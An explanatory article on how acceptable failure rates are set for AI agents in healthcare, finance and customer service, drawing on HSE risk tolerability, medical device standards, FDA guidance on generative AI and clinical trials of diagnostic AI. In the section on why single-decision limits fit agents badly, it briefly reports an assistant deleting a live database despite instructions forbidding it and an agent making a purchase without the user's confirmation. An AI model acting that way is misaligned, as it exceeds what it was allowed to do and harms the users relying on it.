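# Acceptable failure rates for AI agents in healthcare, finance and customer service

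## What an acceptable failure rate is

An acceptable failure rate is the share of cases that an automated system may get wrong before the people responsible for it have to stop using it. Engineers set such rates for aircraft and nuclear plants long before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence (AI). They matter for AI now because companies have begun to let AI agents renew prescriptions, send payments and settle refund requests, and no such agent gets every case right.

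An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and carries out a task of several steps, using tools and taking actions with limited human direction. The term has no agreed definition, but Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists common features in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026): some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user sets. A system that looks up a shop order, applies the returns policy and refunds the customer fits this description, but a chatbot that only explains the policy does not. US federal documents may call AI "super intelligence" (SI), because President Trump ordered agencies on 29 September 2026 to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The new term incorporates the existing legal definition of AI, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order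 Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), and implies no particular level of ability.

### Failures, rates and limits

A failure is an output or action that does not meet a stated requirement, whether or not it causes harm. Someone has to write the requirement down first, or two reviewers reading the same log will count failures differently. The requirement can cover how the agent worked as well as what it produced. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts policy violations, unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe tool use as failures, so an agent that opens a stranger's file to pay a refund has failed even if the customer was owed the money. It also counts a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning. That seems strict for a refund, where the customer mostly cares about the money, but much less so for a diagnosis that a doctor will rely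 on.

An agent that lacks the grounds to decide a case may hand it to a person, which is called escalation. Pan and colleagues treat this as reliable behaviour and score it as a success. An agent that escalated every case would therefore have a failure rate of zero without resolving any itself, so a failure rate should be reported with the escalation rate.

Severity is how much harm a failure does if nothing stops it. Standard tests of agents mostly report average success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) objects that this average does not distinguish a harmless formatting error from the deletion of someone's files. The paper's own scoring gives each rule violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, for low, medium or high severity.

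The failure rate is the number of failures divided by a stated unit of use. Forty wrong refunds could be a very poor result if the agent handled 400 requests (a 10% failure rate) or a very good one if it handled four million (0.001%). Pan and colleagues criticize public records of AI incidents for rarely including how much the system was used.

The choice of unit can change the failure rate a great deal. Suppose a refund agent takes ten steps per request, and one step in 2,000 goes wrong and spoils the result. If errors are independent, the agent fails on 0.05% of steps but about 0.5% of requests. A customer who makes four requests a year has roughly a 2% chance of at least one failure, and a shop with 200,000 requests a year will see about 1,000 failures. A board would react very differently to "0.05%" than to "1,000 failures a year", although both describe the same agent.

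A limit is the failure rate above which the operator may not use the system. A trigger is a measured rate or event that requires a set response, such as added review or suspension. Operators usually want a trigger to occur before the failure rate reaches the limit. A shop might set a limit of 0.5% of requests and bring in human reviewers whenever a week's rate passes 0.3%. A trigger can also be a single event, such as one payment to a stranger's account.

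Neither number means much without the conditions under which it was measured. Pan and colleagues want any reliability claim to state the intended users, the expected inputs and the tools the system relies on. They also want the operator to retest the affected parts whenever a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes. When a supplier updates an agent's model every few months, the evidence behind a limit therefore goes out of date fairly quickly.

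### Expected harm

Volume, rate and severity combine in one formula:

expected harm = number of tasks × failure rate × average harm per failure

Rabanser and colleagues multiply the last two terms, the probability of a violation and its expected severity, and trace the idea to Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition of risk. Multiplying the risk per task by the number of tasks per year gives a yearly total. The table applies the same failure rate, 0.5% per task, to three agents. The volumes and costs are illustrative.

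| Agent's task | Tasks a year | Failures a year | Average harm per failure | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription renewals | 20,000 | 100 | £2,000 | £200,000 |
| Payments | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | £150 | £750,000 |
| Refund requests | 200,000 | 1,000 | £20 | £20,000 |

The renewal agent has the fewest failures but does ten times as much harm as the refund agent. The payment agent does the most harm, mainly because of its volume. If the most harm acceptable from each agent were £20,000 a year, the refund agent could stay at 0.5% (one failure in 200), but the renewal agent would have to get down to one in 2,000 and the payment agent to one in 7,500. Whether 0.5% is acceptable therefore depends on how many cases an agent handles and how much harm each failure does.

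Adding up illness and lost money in one total requires putting a price on injury, which regulators do even though many people dislike it. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), valued preventing a death at about £1 million in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, its 2001 account of how it makes decisions. The HSE added that this was not the value society or a court would put on a real person's life.

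A more serious weakness is that the formula works with averages. A hundred failed renewals at £2,000 each cost £200,000. Ninety-nine short delays at £20 each and one injury costing £198,000 come to almost the same total, but most people would not regard the two records as equivalent. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would look respectable on average. They instead make it a hard constraint that safety must not worsen. This suggests setting separate limits for each grade of severity and using the formula to compare failures within a grade.

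### Four ways to express tolerance

Very few rules contain anything like the formula. They express tolerance for error in one of four ways:

- A numerical limit fixes the rate itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration's target, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.
- A comparison ties the system to a person or to an existing system. A study of scan-reading software might have to show that it misses no more tumours than radiologists do, within a margin fixed in advance.
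- A duty to follow a sound process governs how the operator works and leaves the rate open. IMDA, whose framework is guidance, asks organisations to assess an agent's risks, test it before deployment and monitor it afterwards.
- A duty to put each error right applies after the fact. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), tells businesses to act quickly if a refund agent keeps overlooking an extended returns period, and warns that firms that break the law may have to compensate customers.

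A numerical limit is the easiest of these to check but the hardest to justify, because it is difficult to explain why the limit should be 0.5% and not 0.4%. Comparison with humans avoids this problem by applying the tolerance people already have for each other's mistakes, but it only works if someone has measured how often humans fail. A process duty suits cases where nobody knows the right number yet, though two firms can both comply and have very different failure rates. A duty to correct errors sets no maximum rate, but it discourages failures because each one brings another complaint to settle.

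Several of these tests can easily apply to one agent, and passing one does not exempt it from the others. A refund agent that makes half as many mistakes as the staff it replaced would compare well with them, but the customers it wrongly turned away would still be entitled to their refunds.

### Broadly acceptable, tolerable and unacceptable risk

Safety regulators have worked for decades on how to set numerical limits. HSE's tolerability of risk framework, which grew out of its work on nuclear power stations, divides risks into three regions. The table shows HSE's guideline boundaries between them for an individual's annual risk of death.

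| Region | Annual risk of death | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | The activity stops or changes, whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between the two boundaries | The operator assesses the risk, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | The operator keeps up good practice, and the regulator does not usually ask for more |

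A tolerable risk is one that people put up with because they want what comes with it, such as a job or an electricity supply, while expecting someone to keep working to reduce it. "As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, describes how far the risk should be reduced. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, required operators of major chemical sites to ask what more they could do and why they had not done it. If a measure looked reasonable, they had to adopt it unless its cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

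Gross disproportion deliberately favours safety over cost. The chemical-site guidance uses the ratio of a measure's cost to the value of the harm it prevents. Its assumption is that an operator in the tolerable region should accept a ratio of at least 1, and a higher one as the risk approaches the unacceptable region. According to the guidance, 10 is a suggested maximum, but it is unclear how the ratio should rise. With a prevented death valued at £1.65 million, the 2008 figure, an operator near the top of the tolerable region might have to spend up to £16.5 million to prevent one death.

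HSE did not rely on a single test because each has drawbacks. A fixed limit tends to push regulators towards unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on the risk one person may have to bear. Requiring the best available technology everywhere would, in HSE's example, make furniture manufacturers keep their factories as clean as a medicines plant. The three regions combine the tests, with a fixed limit at the top and mostly cost-benefit reasoning below it.

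HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 389,000 in services, all far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE's business plan for 2025 to 2026 gives 138 workers killed at work, in a country with more than 30 million people in employment. HSE can still act on a risk low enough to count as broadly acceptable. The public's yearly risk of dying from a gas incident in the late 1990s was about 1 in 1.5 million, yet HSE took enforcement action because the victims were often young tenants whose landlords had skipped a cheap safety check.

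The principles are still in force. In June 2025, HSE was moving the framework to new web pages and said it did not intend to change the principles, though its ALARP guidelines for inspectors were under review.

HSE did not write its scale for prescriptions, but it can be applied to an AI agent that renews them. A patient with four renewals a year, each with a 0.5% chance of failure, faces about a 2% chance of at least one failure. To keep that patient's risk of death below 1 in 10,000 a year, no more than one failure in 200 could be fatal. To reach the broadly acceptable region, no more than one in 20,000 could be. Agents that handle refunds or payments can borrow the scale's structure of a ceiling, a floor and a duty to keep improving in between, but not its numbers, which concern only death. HSE had already warned, in its earlier document on nuclear power stations, that exactly the same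 limits do not apply to every industry.

### Why limits for single decisions fit agents badly

Many existing limits are designed for software that takes one input and returns one answer, such as a program that labels a scan. Agents differ from such software in three ways.

AI agents take many steps, so errors accumulate, and an early one can distort everything after it. IMDA gives the example of an invented inventory figure that leads later steps to order far too much or too little. It can also be hard to tell which decision failed. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who follows it. No single part appears to have failed on its own, so checking each part against its own failure limit might not reveal a problem.

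Agents also act, whereas earlier software mostly advised. An error rate can be tolerable for advice partly because the person reading it may notice a mistake. Without that person, the same error rate does more harm, especially when the action cannot be undone. Rabanser and colleagues list real cases, including an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

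The third difference is that one model serves every customer, so the same fault repeats across customers. A second agent that checks the first helps less than it might seem, because agents built on the same model tend to fail together. Pan and colleagues therefore warn against multiplying the agents' failure rates as if their failures were independent. The CMA asks businesses to act especially quickly when a faulty agent deals with large numbers of people.

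Suppose the shop with 200,000 refund requests a year employs 200 clerks, and 1,000 of the requests fall under an extended returns policy. A clerk who misunderstands the policy will get about five of those requests wrong in a year, but an agent with the same misunderstanding will get all 1,000 wrong. If the agent makes no other mistakes, its failure rate is 0.5%, which is within the shop's limit even though it refuses every customer who relied on that policy.

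## How medical device rules sort software by the harm it could do

Medical device regulators sort software by the harm it could do if it failed. A product's class determines how much its manufacturer has to document, test and submit for review, but no class sets a maximum failure rate.

An insulin-dosing app can illustrate the main classification schemes. It reads a diabetic patient's glucose levels and tells the patient how much long-acting insulin to take each day. Too much insulin can push blood sugar low enough to cause a seizure or death.

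### The three classes of IEC 62304

IEC 62304 is the international standard for developing medical device software. The International Electrotechnical Commission first published it in 2006, but the current classification comes from an amendment, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015). The manufacturer works through three questions:

1. Can the software contribute to a hazardous situation, meaning one that exposes people to a source of harm? If not, it is class A.
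2. Is the risk still unacceptable after taking account of controls outside the software? If not, it is again class A.
3. What is the worst injury that could follow? The software is class C if the answer is death or serious injury, and class B if it is anything milder.

Software that nobody has classified counts as class C, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers.

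The standard requires manufacturers to assume, when they classify software, that the probability of failure is 1, so nobody can argue that a ventilator controller belongs in class A because its code rarely fails. Manufacturers tend to overlook that this assumption applies only to classification. Medical Device HQ's *An overview of the IEC 62304 standard and software safety classifications* corrects the misreading that the assumption also makes harm certain. Engineers split the probability of harm into P1, the chance that a hazardous situation arises, and P2, the chance that the situation then hurts someone. Even if the insulin app is certain to fail, the patient may notice that the dose looks wrong, or take it and feel only shaky.

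Controls outside the software can lower its class, whether they are hardware, an independent software system or a healthcare procedure. An insulin pump that cannot deliver more than a set dose, or a nurse who checks every dose, would limit the damage from a bad recommendation. If such a control makes the risk acceptable, the app drops from class C to class A. The manufacturer has to show that the control works, usually through usability tests if the control is a human check.

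A checker inside the same software system does not lower the system's class, however useful it is. Developers of AI agents often have one model check another's work, but if both models are in one product, the check probably would not lower the class.

Each class requires more work than the one below it. In class A, the manufacturer writes down what the software has to do, tests the whole system against those requirements and lists the known defects at release. Class B adds a description of the software's architecture and checks on the individual parts and how they fit together. Class C adds a detailed design for each part. If safety depends on keeping two parts separate, a class C manufacturer must also explain how it keeps them separate. In every class, the test results have to meet pass/fail criteria, but the standard does not set them.

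The Johner Institute thinks many arguments about whether software is class B or C are of little use, because professional developers should do detailed design and test individual parts either way.

A second edition of the standard is in preparation. Its 2025 draft drew almost 1,500 comments, and in July 2026 the Johner Institute expected a final draft in 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029. According to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), the 2025 draft would replace the three classes with two levels. Level I would roughly cover class A, and Level II would cover classes B and C.

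### Acceptable risk under ISO 14971

IEC 62304 relies on the term "unacceptable risk" but leaves its definition to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Under ISO 14971, each manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, whereas HSE publishes boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable risk.

The manufacturer estimates the probability and severity of each possible harm, compares the result with its criteria for acceptable risk, adds controls where the risk is too high and then estimates the risk again. If the risk is still too high and no further controls are practical, the manufacturer may weigh it against the medical benefit. An insulin app that causes a few dangerous drops in blood sugar might pass this test if it prevents many more.

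Suppose the app makes a million recommendations a year, or one a day for about 2,700 patients. The manufacturer estimates that one recommendation in 10,000 is an overdose and assumes that the patient always takes it. Of these overdoses, 30% cause a minor injury, 2% a serious injury and 0.1% a death. The manufacturer's criteria might look like this (all the figures are illustrative):

| Cases of harm per million recommendations | Minor injury | Serious injury | Death |
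|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| 1 to 10 | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| 0.01 to 1 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Less than 0.01 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

A million recommendations include 100 overdoses, which lead to 30 minor injuries, 2 serious injuries and 0.1 deaths. All three figures are unacceptable. The manufacturer therefore adds an independent dose limiter that stops 95% of the overdoses. This reduces the figures to 1.5 minor injuries, 0.1 serious injuries and 0.005 deaths, which are all acceptable.

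These criteria imply a limit on how many overdoses may reach patients. One overdose in 1,000 is fatal, and the manufacturer accepts fewer than 0.01 deaths per million recommendations, so the limit is fewer than ten overdoses per million recommendations. A rival manufacturer that set every boundary ten times higher could allow almost 100 per million. Both manufacturers could follow the standard, although a regulator might question the rival's choice.

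### The same app under international, European and US rules

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published four categories for medical software in 2014. A product's category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and whether the software treats or diagnoses it, drives clinical decisions, or only informs them. Category IV covers software that treats or diagnoses a critical condition.

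Rule 11 of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation classifies software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment by the harm those decisions could cause. The default is class IIa. The software is in class IIb if the decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes, for low, moderate and high risk. It has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices and has most often put them in Class II, the moderate-risk class, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most reached the market because their manufacturers showed that they were "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale.

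The FDA separately assigns software a Basic or Enhanced documentation level. Enhanced applies when a failure could create a probable risk of death or serious injury. The level affects how much documentation the manufacturer submits, but not how much it has to produce.

| Scheme | What the class depends on | Where the insulin app falls |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304 | Worst injury, after outside controls | C, or lower with an effective outside control |
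| IMDRF | Patient's condition and role of the output | III if the condition is serious, IV if it is critical |
| EU Rule 11 | Worst effect of a decision based on the output | III on a strict reading, since an overdose can kill |
| FDA class | Risk, and the controls needed to manage it | II, like earlier software for adjusting insulin |
| FDA documentation level | Worst injury, before any controls | Enhanced |

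The app is at or near the top of every scale except the FDA's three classes, where it falls in Class II. That class is for devices whose risks the FDA believes it can manage with specific requirements, and the FDA already has such requirements for insulin software. The schemes also differ in how they account for risk controls. A dose limiter that moved the app from class C to class A under IEC 62304 would leave its FDA documentation level at Enhanced.

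### Software that escapes device regulation

Some healthcare software falls outside these US classes. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for running a healthcare facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, or storing and displaying certain data. An agent that books a clinic's appointments would therefore probably not be a medical device, whatever its error rate.

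The act also excludes clinical decision support, meaning software that helps health professionals decide what to do. The FDA issued new guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. Danzis and Dworkin, two lawyers at the firm Covington, set out the four conditions in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* (2026):

- The software does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns.
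- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It makes recommendations to health professionals about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets those professionals review the basis for its recommendations independently.

Under the previous guidance, from 2022, software had to offer a list of options to qualify. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, the software might suggest one approved drug for a doctor to consider. The new guidance does not explain how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. The FDA changed its enforcement policy, not its reading of the law, so a later administration could reverse the change fairly easily.

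The exclusion depends on who receives the advice, not on how often it is wrong. A program that suggests an antibiotic to a doctor may be excluded from device regulation, but one that gives the same advice to a patient is not. An agent that sends the prescription itself would not be excluded either, because no professional reviews its recommendation first. Danzis and Dworkin note that the guidance does not directly address medical chatbots or AI-generated prescription renewals.

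### The FDA's grid for generative AI

The FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released on 18 August 2026, proposes a way to account for independence. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and it does not change policy.

The paper contains a grid in which risk rises along two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, with four levels: providing information without directing an action, providing information that directs an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The second is the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

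In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the consultancy Innolitics goes through the FDA's examples. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is only information, but it ranks high because a wrong answer can be fatal. Advice on adjusting long-acting insulin also ranks high, so the insulin app would too, even though the patient gives the injection. An agent that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat acts alone, but it ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, where a mistake can cause fatal bleeding.

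A manufacturer cannot lower its software's risk ranking by adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction. Software for patients may rank as higher risk than software for clinicians, because patients are less able to judge whether an answer is reliable. The FDA also asks how to treat conversations that begin with general information and become more directive, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Sending too many or too few people to hospital counts as a safety problem.

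*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid with ISO 14971. On this reading, independence stands for the probability of harm, because with less oversight, more errors reach the patient. But that probability also depends on how often the agent makes errors, which independence doesn't measure.

The FDA has also not said how the grid relates to Classes I to III or how much evidence each part would require, as the law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

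Comments were due by 19 October 2026, and the FDA received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, supports the two axes in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on them. It fears that the grid could become a new classification system in practice. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage manufacturers to design around the categories instead of reducing risk. This concern seems fair, since the line between informing and directing is blurry and a manufacturer could avoid a lot of work if its device fell on the lower-risk side.

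*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them.

### Why the classes contain no failure rate

These schemes determine how much evidence a manufacturer needs, but they don't limit how often its software may be wrong. Suppose one insulin app recommends an overdose one time in 1,000 and another one time in a million. Both would fall into the same IEC class, the same EU class and the same part of the FDA's grid. A reviewer who saw the test results might well reject the worse app, but the app's class would not specify the highest acceptable error rate.

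The usual reply is that software fails differently from hardware. Motors wear out at different times, so an engineer can run a hundred of them and estimate a failure rate. A software fault is systematic, meaning that every copy has it from the start and fails whenever the conditions that trigger it occur.

Suppose the insulin app miscounts doses on the night the clocks go back. It fails for every patient that night and works on the other 364. The average failure rate is about 0.3% of nights, but nobody could have used that figure in advance, because anyone who knew enough to calculate it would have fixed the fault. IEC 62304 avoids relying on a made-up probability by assuming the software will fail and sorting it by the injury that could result.

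The reply is convincing for conventional software but weaker for AI agents. A language model can answer the same question correctly nine times and wrongly the tenth, so a manufacturer can measure its error rate by running it on thousands of cases. Agents also have systematic faults, such as consistently misapplying a policy, and no test can cover everything a patient might type, so the measured rate applies only to cases like the ones in the test.

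Even so, a rate measured under stated conditions is much better than a guess, and manufacturers can already use one under ISO 14971. In the insulin example, the manufacturer could get its estimate of one overdose in 10,000 recommendations by testing the app, then check whether that rate meets its own criteria.

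## How medical AI is given a pass mark

The study a manufacturer runs before selling a device often determines how often the device may be wrong, whereas the device's class does not. The study's designers can set a performance threshold in advance, require the system to do about as well as current practice, or compare it with clinicians doing the same task. The FDA used a preset threshold for the first AI system it allowed to make a diagnosis alone, and it is considering comparison with clinicians for generative AI.

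### A fixed goal: IDx-DR

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether it has detected "more than mild" disease. No clinician has to interpret the photographs. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and the rest come back for another test later.

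*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics and could fully analyse 819 of them. Expert graders decided who had the disease the software tests for, using better photographs and without seeing the software's answers. The trial had a numerical pass mark, called a performance goal, for sensitivity and another for specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears.

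| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 85% | 82.5% |
| Level the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Correct results | 173 of 198 | 556 of 621 |
| Result after statistical adjustment | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The designers used goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity to work out how many people to enrol, but the statistical test used lower thresholds of 75% and 77.5%. Measured sensitivity was above 85%, but its confidence interval extended down to 81.8%, so the trial showed that true sensitivity was above 75%, not that it was above 85%. Specificity comfortably passed both its goal and its threshold.

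The paper says the goals reflected expected enrolment and regulatory requirements, and gives some context. Sensitivity is the safety measure because a false alarm only leads to an extra visit to a specialist, who checks the eyes before treating anything. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining eyes by hand caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, measured against the same grading standard. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes kept to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, so for many the alternative to the AI was no examination. These facts make a sensitivity goal of 85% look reasonable, but they would support 80% or 90% about as well.

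The goals also did not account for how severe the disease was. IDx-DR missed 25 people with the disease, but it flagged 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form. Most of the people it missed had milder disease that a later test might still catch.

Another 33 people got no result because the software rejected their photographs as too poor, and ten of them had the disease. The sensitivity figure excludes them. Counting those ten as missed would reduce it to about 83%, but that would be harsh because the FDA, in its warnings for the product, tells clinics to retest or refer anyone without a result, which amounts to escalation.

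An almost identical version had achieved 97% sensitivity in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to clinic staff, who had only four hours' training and took worse photographs than professionals. They also note that the graders' photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina. A company that set its goal from laboratory results could easily have failed its trial.

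The FDA's rule for later retinal software, reproduced with its decision in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, requires manufacturers to report sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals. It sets no minimum for either, so 85% did not become a general standard.

### A margin around current practice: the Swedish mammography trial

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new system is worse than current practice by more than a margin fixed in advance, so it does not need an absolute pass mark.

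Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's breast screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. According to Lund University, the AI marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. Because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, the trial did not test AI working alone.

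The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, breast cancers diagnosed between screenings or within two years of the last one. The trial had to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI than without it, a limit called the margin.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

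The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported screening narrowly passed because the upper end of the interval was below 1.2, the limit set by a 20% margin. It would have failed with a 15% margin. The 12% reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant, but the improvement in sensitivity was.

A 20% margin allows few extra cases because interval cancers are rare. Applied to the radiologists' rate, it allows about 0.35 more per 1,000 women, or 350 in a programme that screens a million. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the programme gets in return. In an interim analysis of this trial, AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. A health service short of radiologists might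 accept a small risk of worse results in exchange for that reduction, and the trial's best estimate was that results improved.

A system can also pass a non-inferiority test while sharing its comparator's weaknesses. Screening by two radiologists missed about a quarter of the cancers and AI-supported screening missed about a fifth, so neither would have reached IDx-DR's 85% sensitivity goal, although the figures are not strictly comparable because the diseases and the methods of confirming them differ. If each new system is compared only with the previous one, losses can accumulate. If three successive systems each had 20% more interval cancers than their comparator, the third would have 73% more than the original radiologists. Keeping the original comparator, or setting a fixed minimum alongside the margin, would prevent this.

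### Comparison with clinicians

Experts or later diagnoses can establish the right answer for a retinal photograph or a mammogram, but a conversation about chest pain may have several acceptable answers. In its discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA therefore considers assessing such devices roughly the way doctors are assessed, with an examination followed by supervised practice.

A medical AI device could be compared with a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care. Another option is to compare it with "a median clinician in practice", a phrase from a passage quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The device might pass if it did at least as well as the reference clinician on the same task.

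Whether an agent passes could depend on whether it is compared with the median doctor or a panel of doctors. Suppose five doctors each review the same 100 renewal requests and make 2, 4, 6, 9 and 15 mistakes. The median doctor makes six. If the five discussed every case and agreed on an answer, they might make only one. An agent that made five mistakes would pass against the median doctor but fail against the panel. The FDA also leaves open whether the reference should be a generalist or a specialist, and whether to test the device alone or with the clinician who uses it.

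The examination, which the FDA calls device benchmarking, could cover ten elements. Innolitics lists them with the behaviour each would test:

| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies and escalating | Escalating too late, too rarely or too often |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation, without refusing legitimate requests |
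| Safety | Handling uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions, no premature conclusion |
| Clinical proficiency | Working with numbers | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
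| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clear language, empathy, no coercion |
| Generalisability | Reliability | Consistent answers to repeated or reworded questions |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Differences by demographics, dialect, accent or literacy |
| Agentic | Taking actions safely | Safe plans, recognising tool errors, human checks before irreversible actions |

The agentic element matters most for a system that acts on its own. For a prescription agent, a tester could make the pharmacy database return an error and see whether the agent notices or sends the prescription anyway. Pan and colleagues score escalation as success, which could reward an agent for sending every patient to hospital. Under the safety elements, that agent would fail for escalating too often.

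Manufacturers would choose the elements that suit a device's use and risk, and set the acceptance criteria before testing. They would test the finished product, not just the foundation model (the general-purpose AI model) inside it. People or another AI model could mark the answers, but either would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the foundation model's developer. Public test sets have known weaknesses, such as questions the model saw in training, so the FDA is considering whether third parties could maintain test sets and run some of the tests, according to Arnold & Porter.

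Good marks might not translate into good care, so the manufacturer would then confirm the results in one or more of five ways, which Innolitics lists in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

- **Retrospective evaluation:** the device answers questions from past patients.
- **Shadow deployment:** it runs in a real clinic, but nobody treating patients sees its output.
- **Standardised patients:** trained actors consult it.
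- **Clinician adjudication:** clinicians judge its work on real cases.
- **A prospective study:** researchers follow patients while the device is in use, sometimes in a randomised trial.

So far, the FDA has proposed a method for setting a pass mark, but no minimum scores or sample sizes. It asks how to set sample sizes in one of its 26 questions, and says it might not require a prospective study for every device.

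### Trading evidence before sale for monitoring afterwards

The FDA is also asking whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device before sale if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes three ways the manufacturer could monitor the device: repeating the benchmarks against thresholds fixed in advance, having clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watching for performance that worsens as patients, data or the underlying model change.

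Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before sale measures one version of the model on one group of patients, often months before launch, whereas monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. It also argues that companies would benefit financially by paying for more of the evidence after they had started earning money. Innolitics sells this kind of work to device companies, but its point about the limits of a single study is sound. It has suggested rerunning the tests every night to catch unannounced changes to the underlying model.

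When monitoring replaces prior evidence, patients are exposed to the failures it finds. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 renewals a month with a failure rate of 0.5%, and clinicians review a random 200 of them. About 50 renewals fail each month, but the reviewers see only about one. It could take them months to notice that the rate had doubled. Monitoring is therefore a better substitute for prior evidence when failures are mild and reversible than when a single failure can kill a patient.

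Manufacturers can already use a predetermined change control plan to manage updates. The plan describes the changes a manufacturer may want to make and how it will test them. If the FDA clears the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

### UpDoc: conversation outside, fixed rules inside

UpDoc, an insulin app for adults with type 2 diabetes, has such a plan. The FDA cleared the app on 23 December 2025 as substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator (FDA, 2025).

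A clinician first sets the patient's treatment plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient can then speak or type to the UpDoc Agent, a conversational program, to report blood sugar readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken. A separate part of the software calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules.

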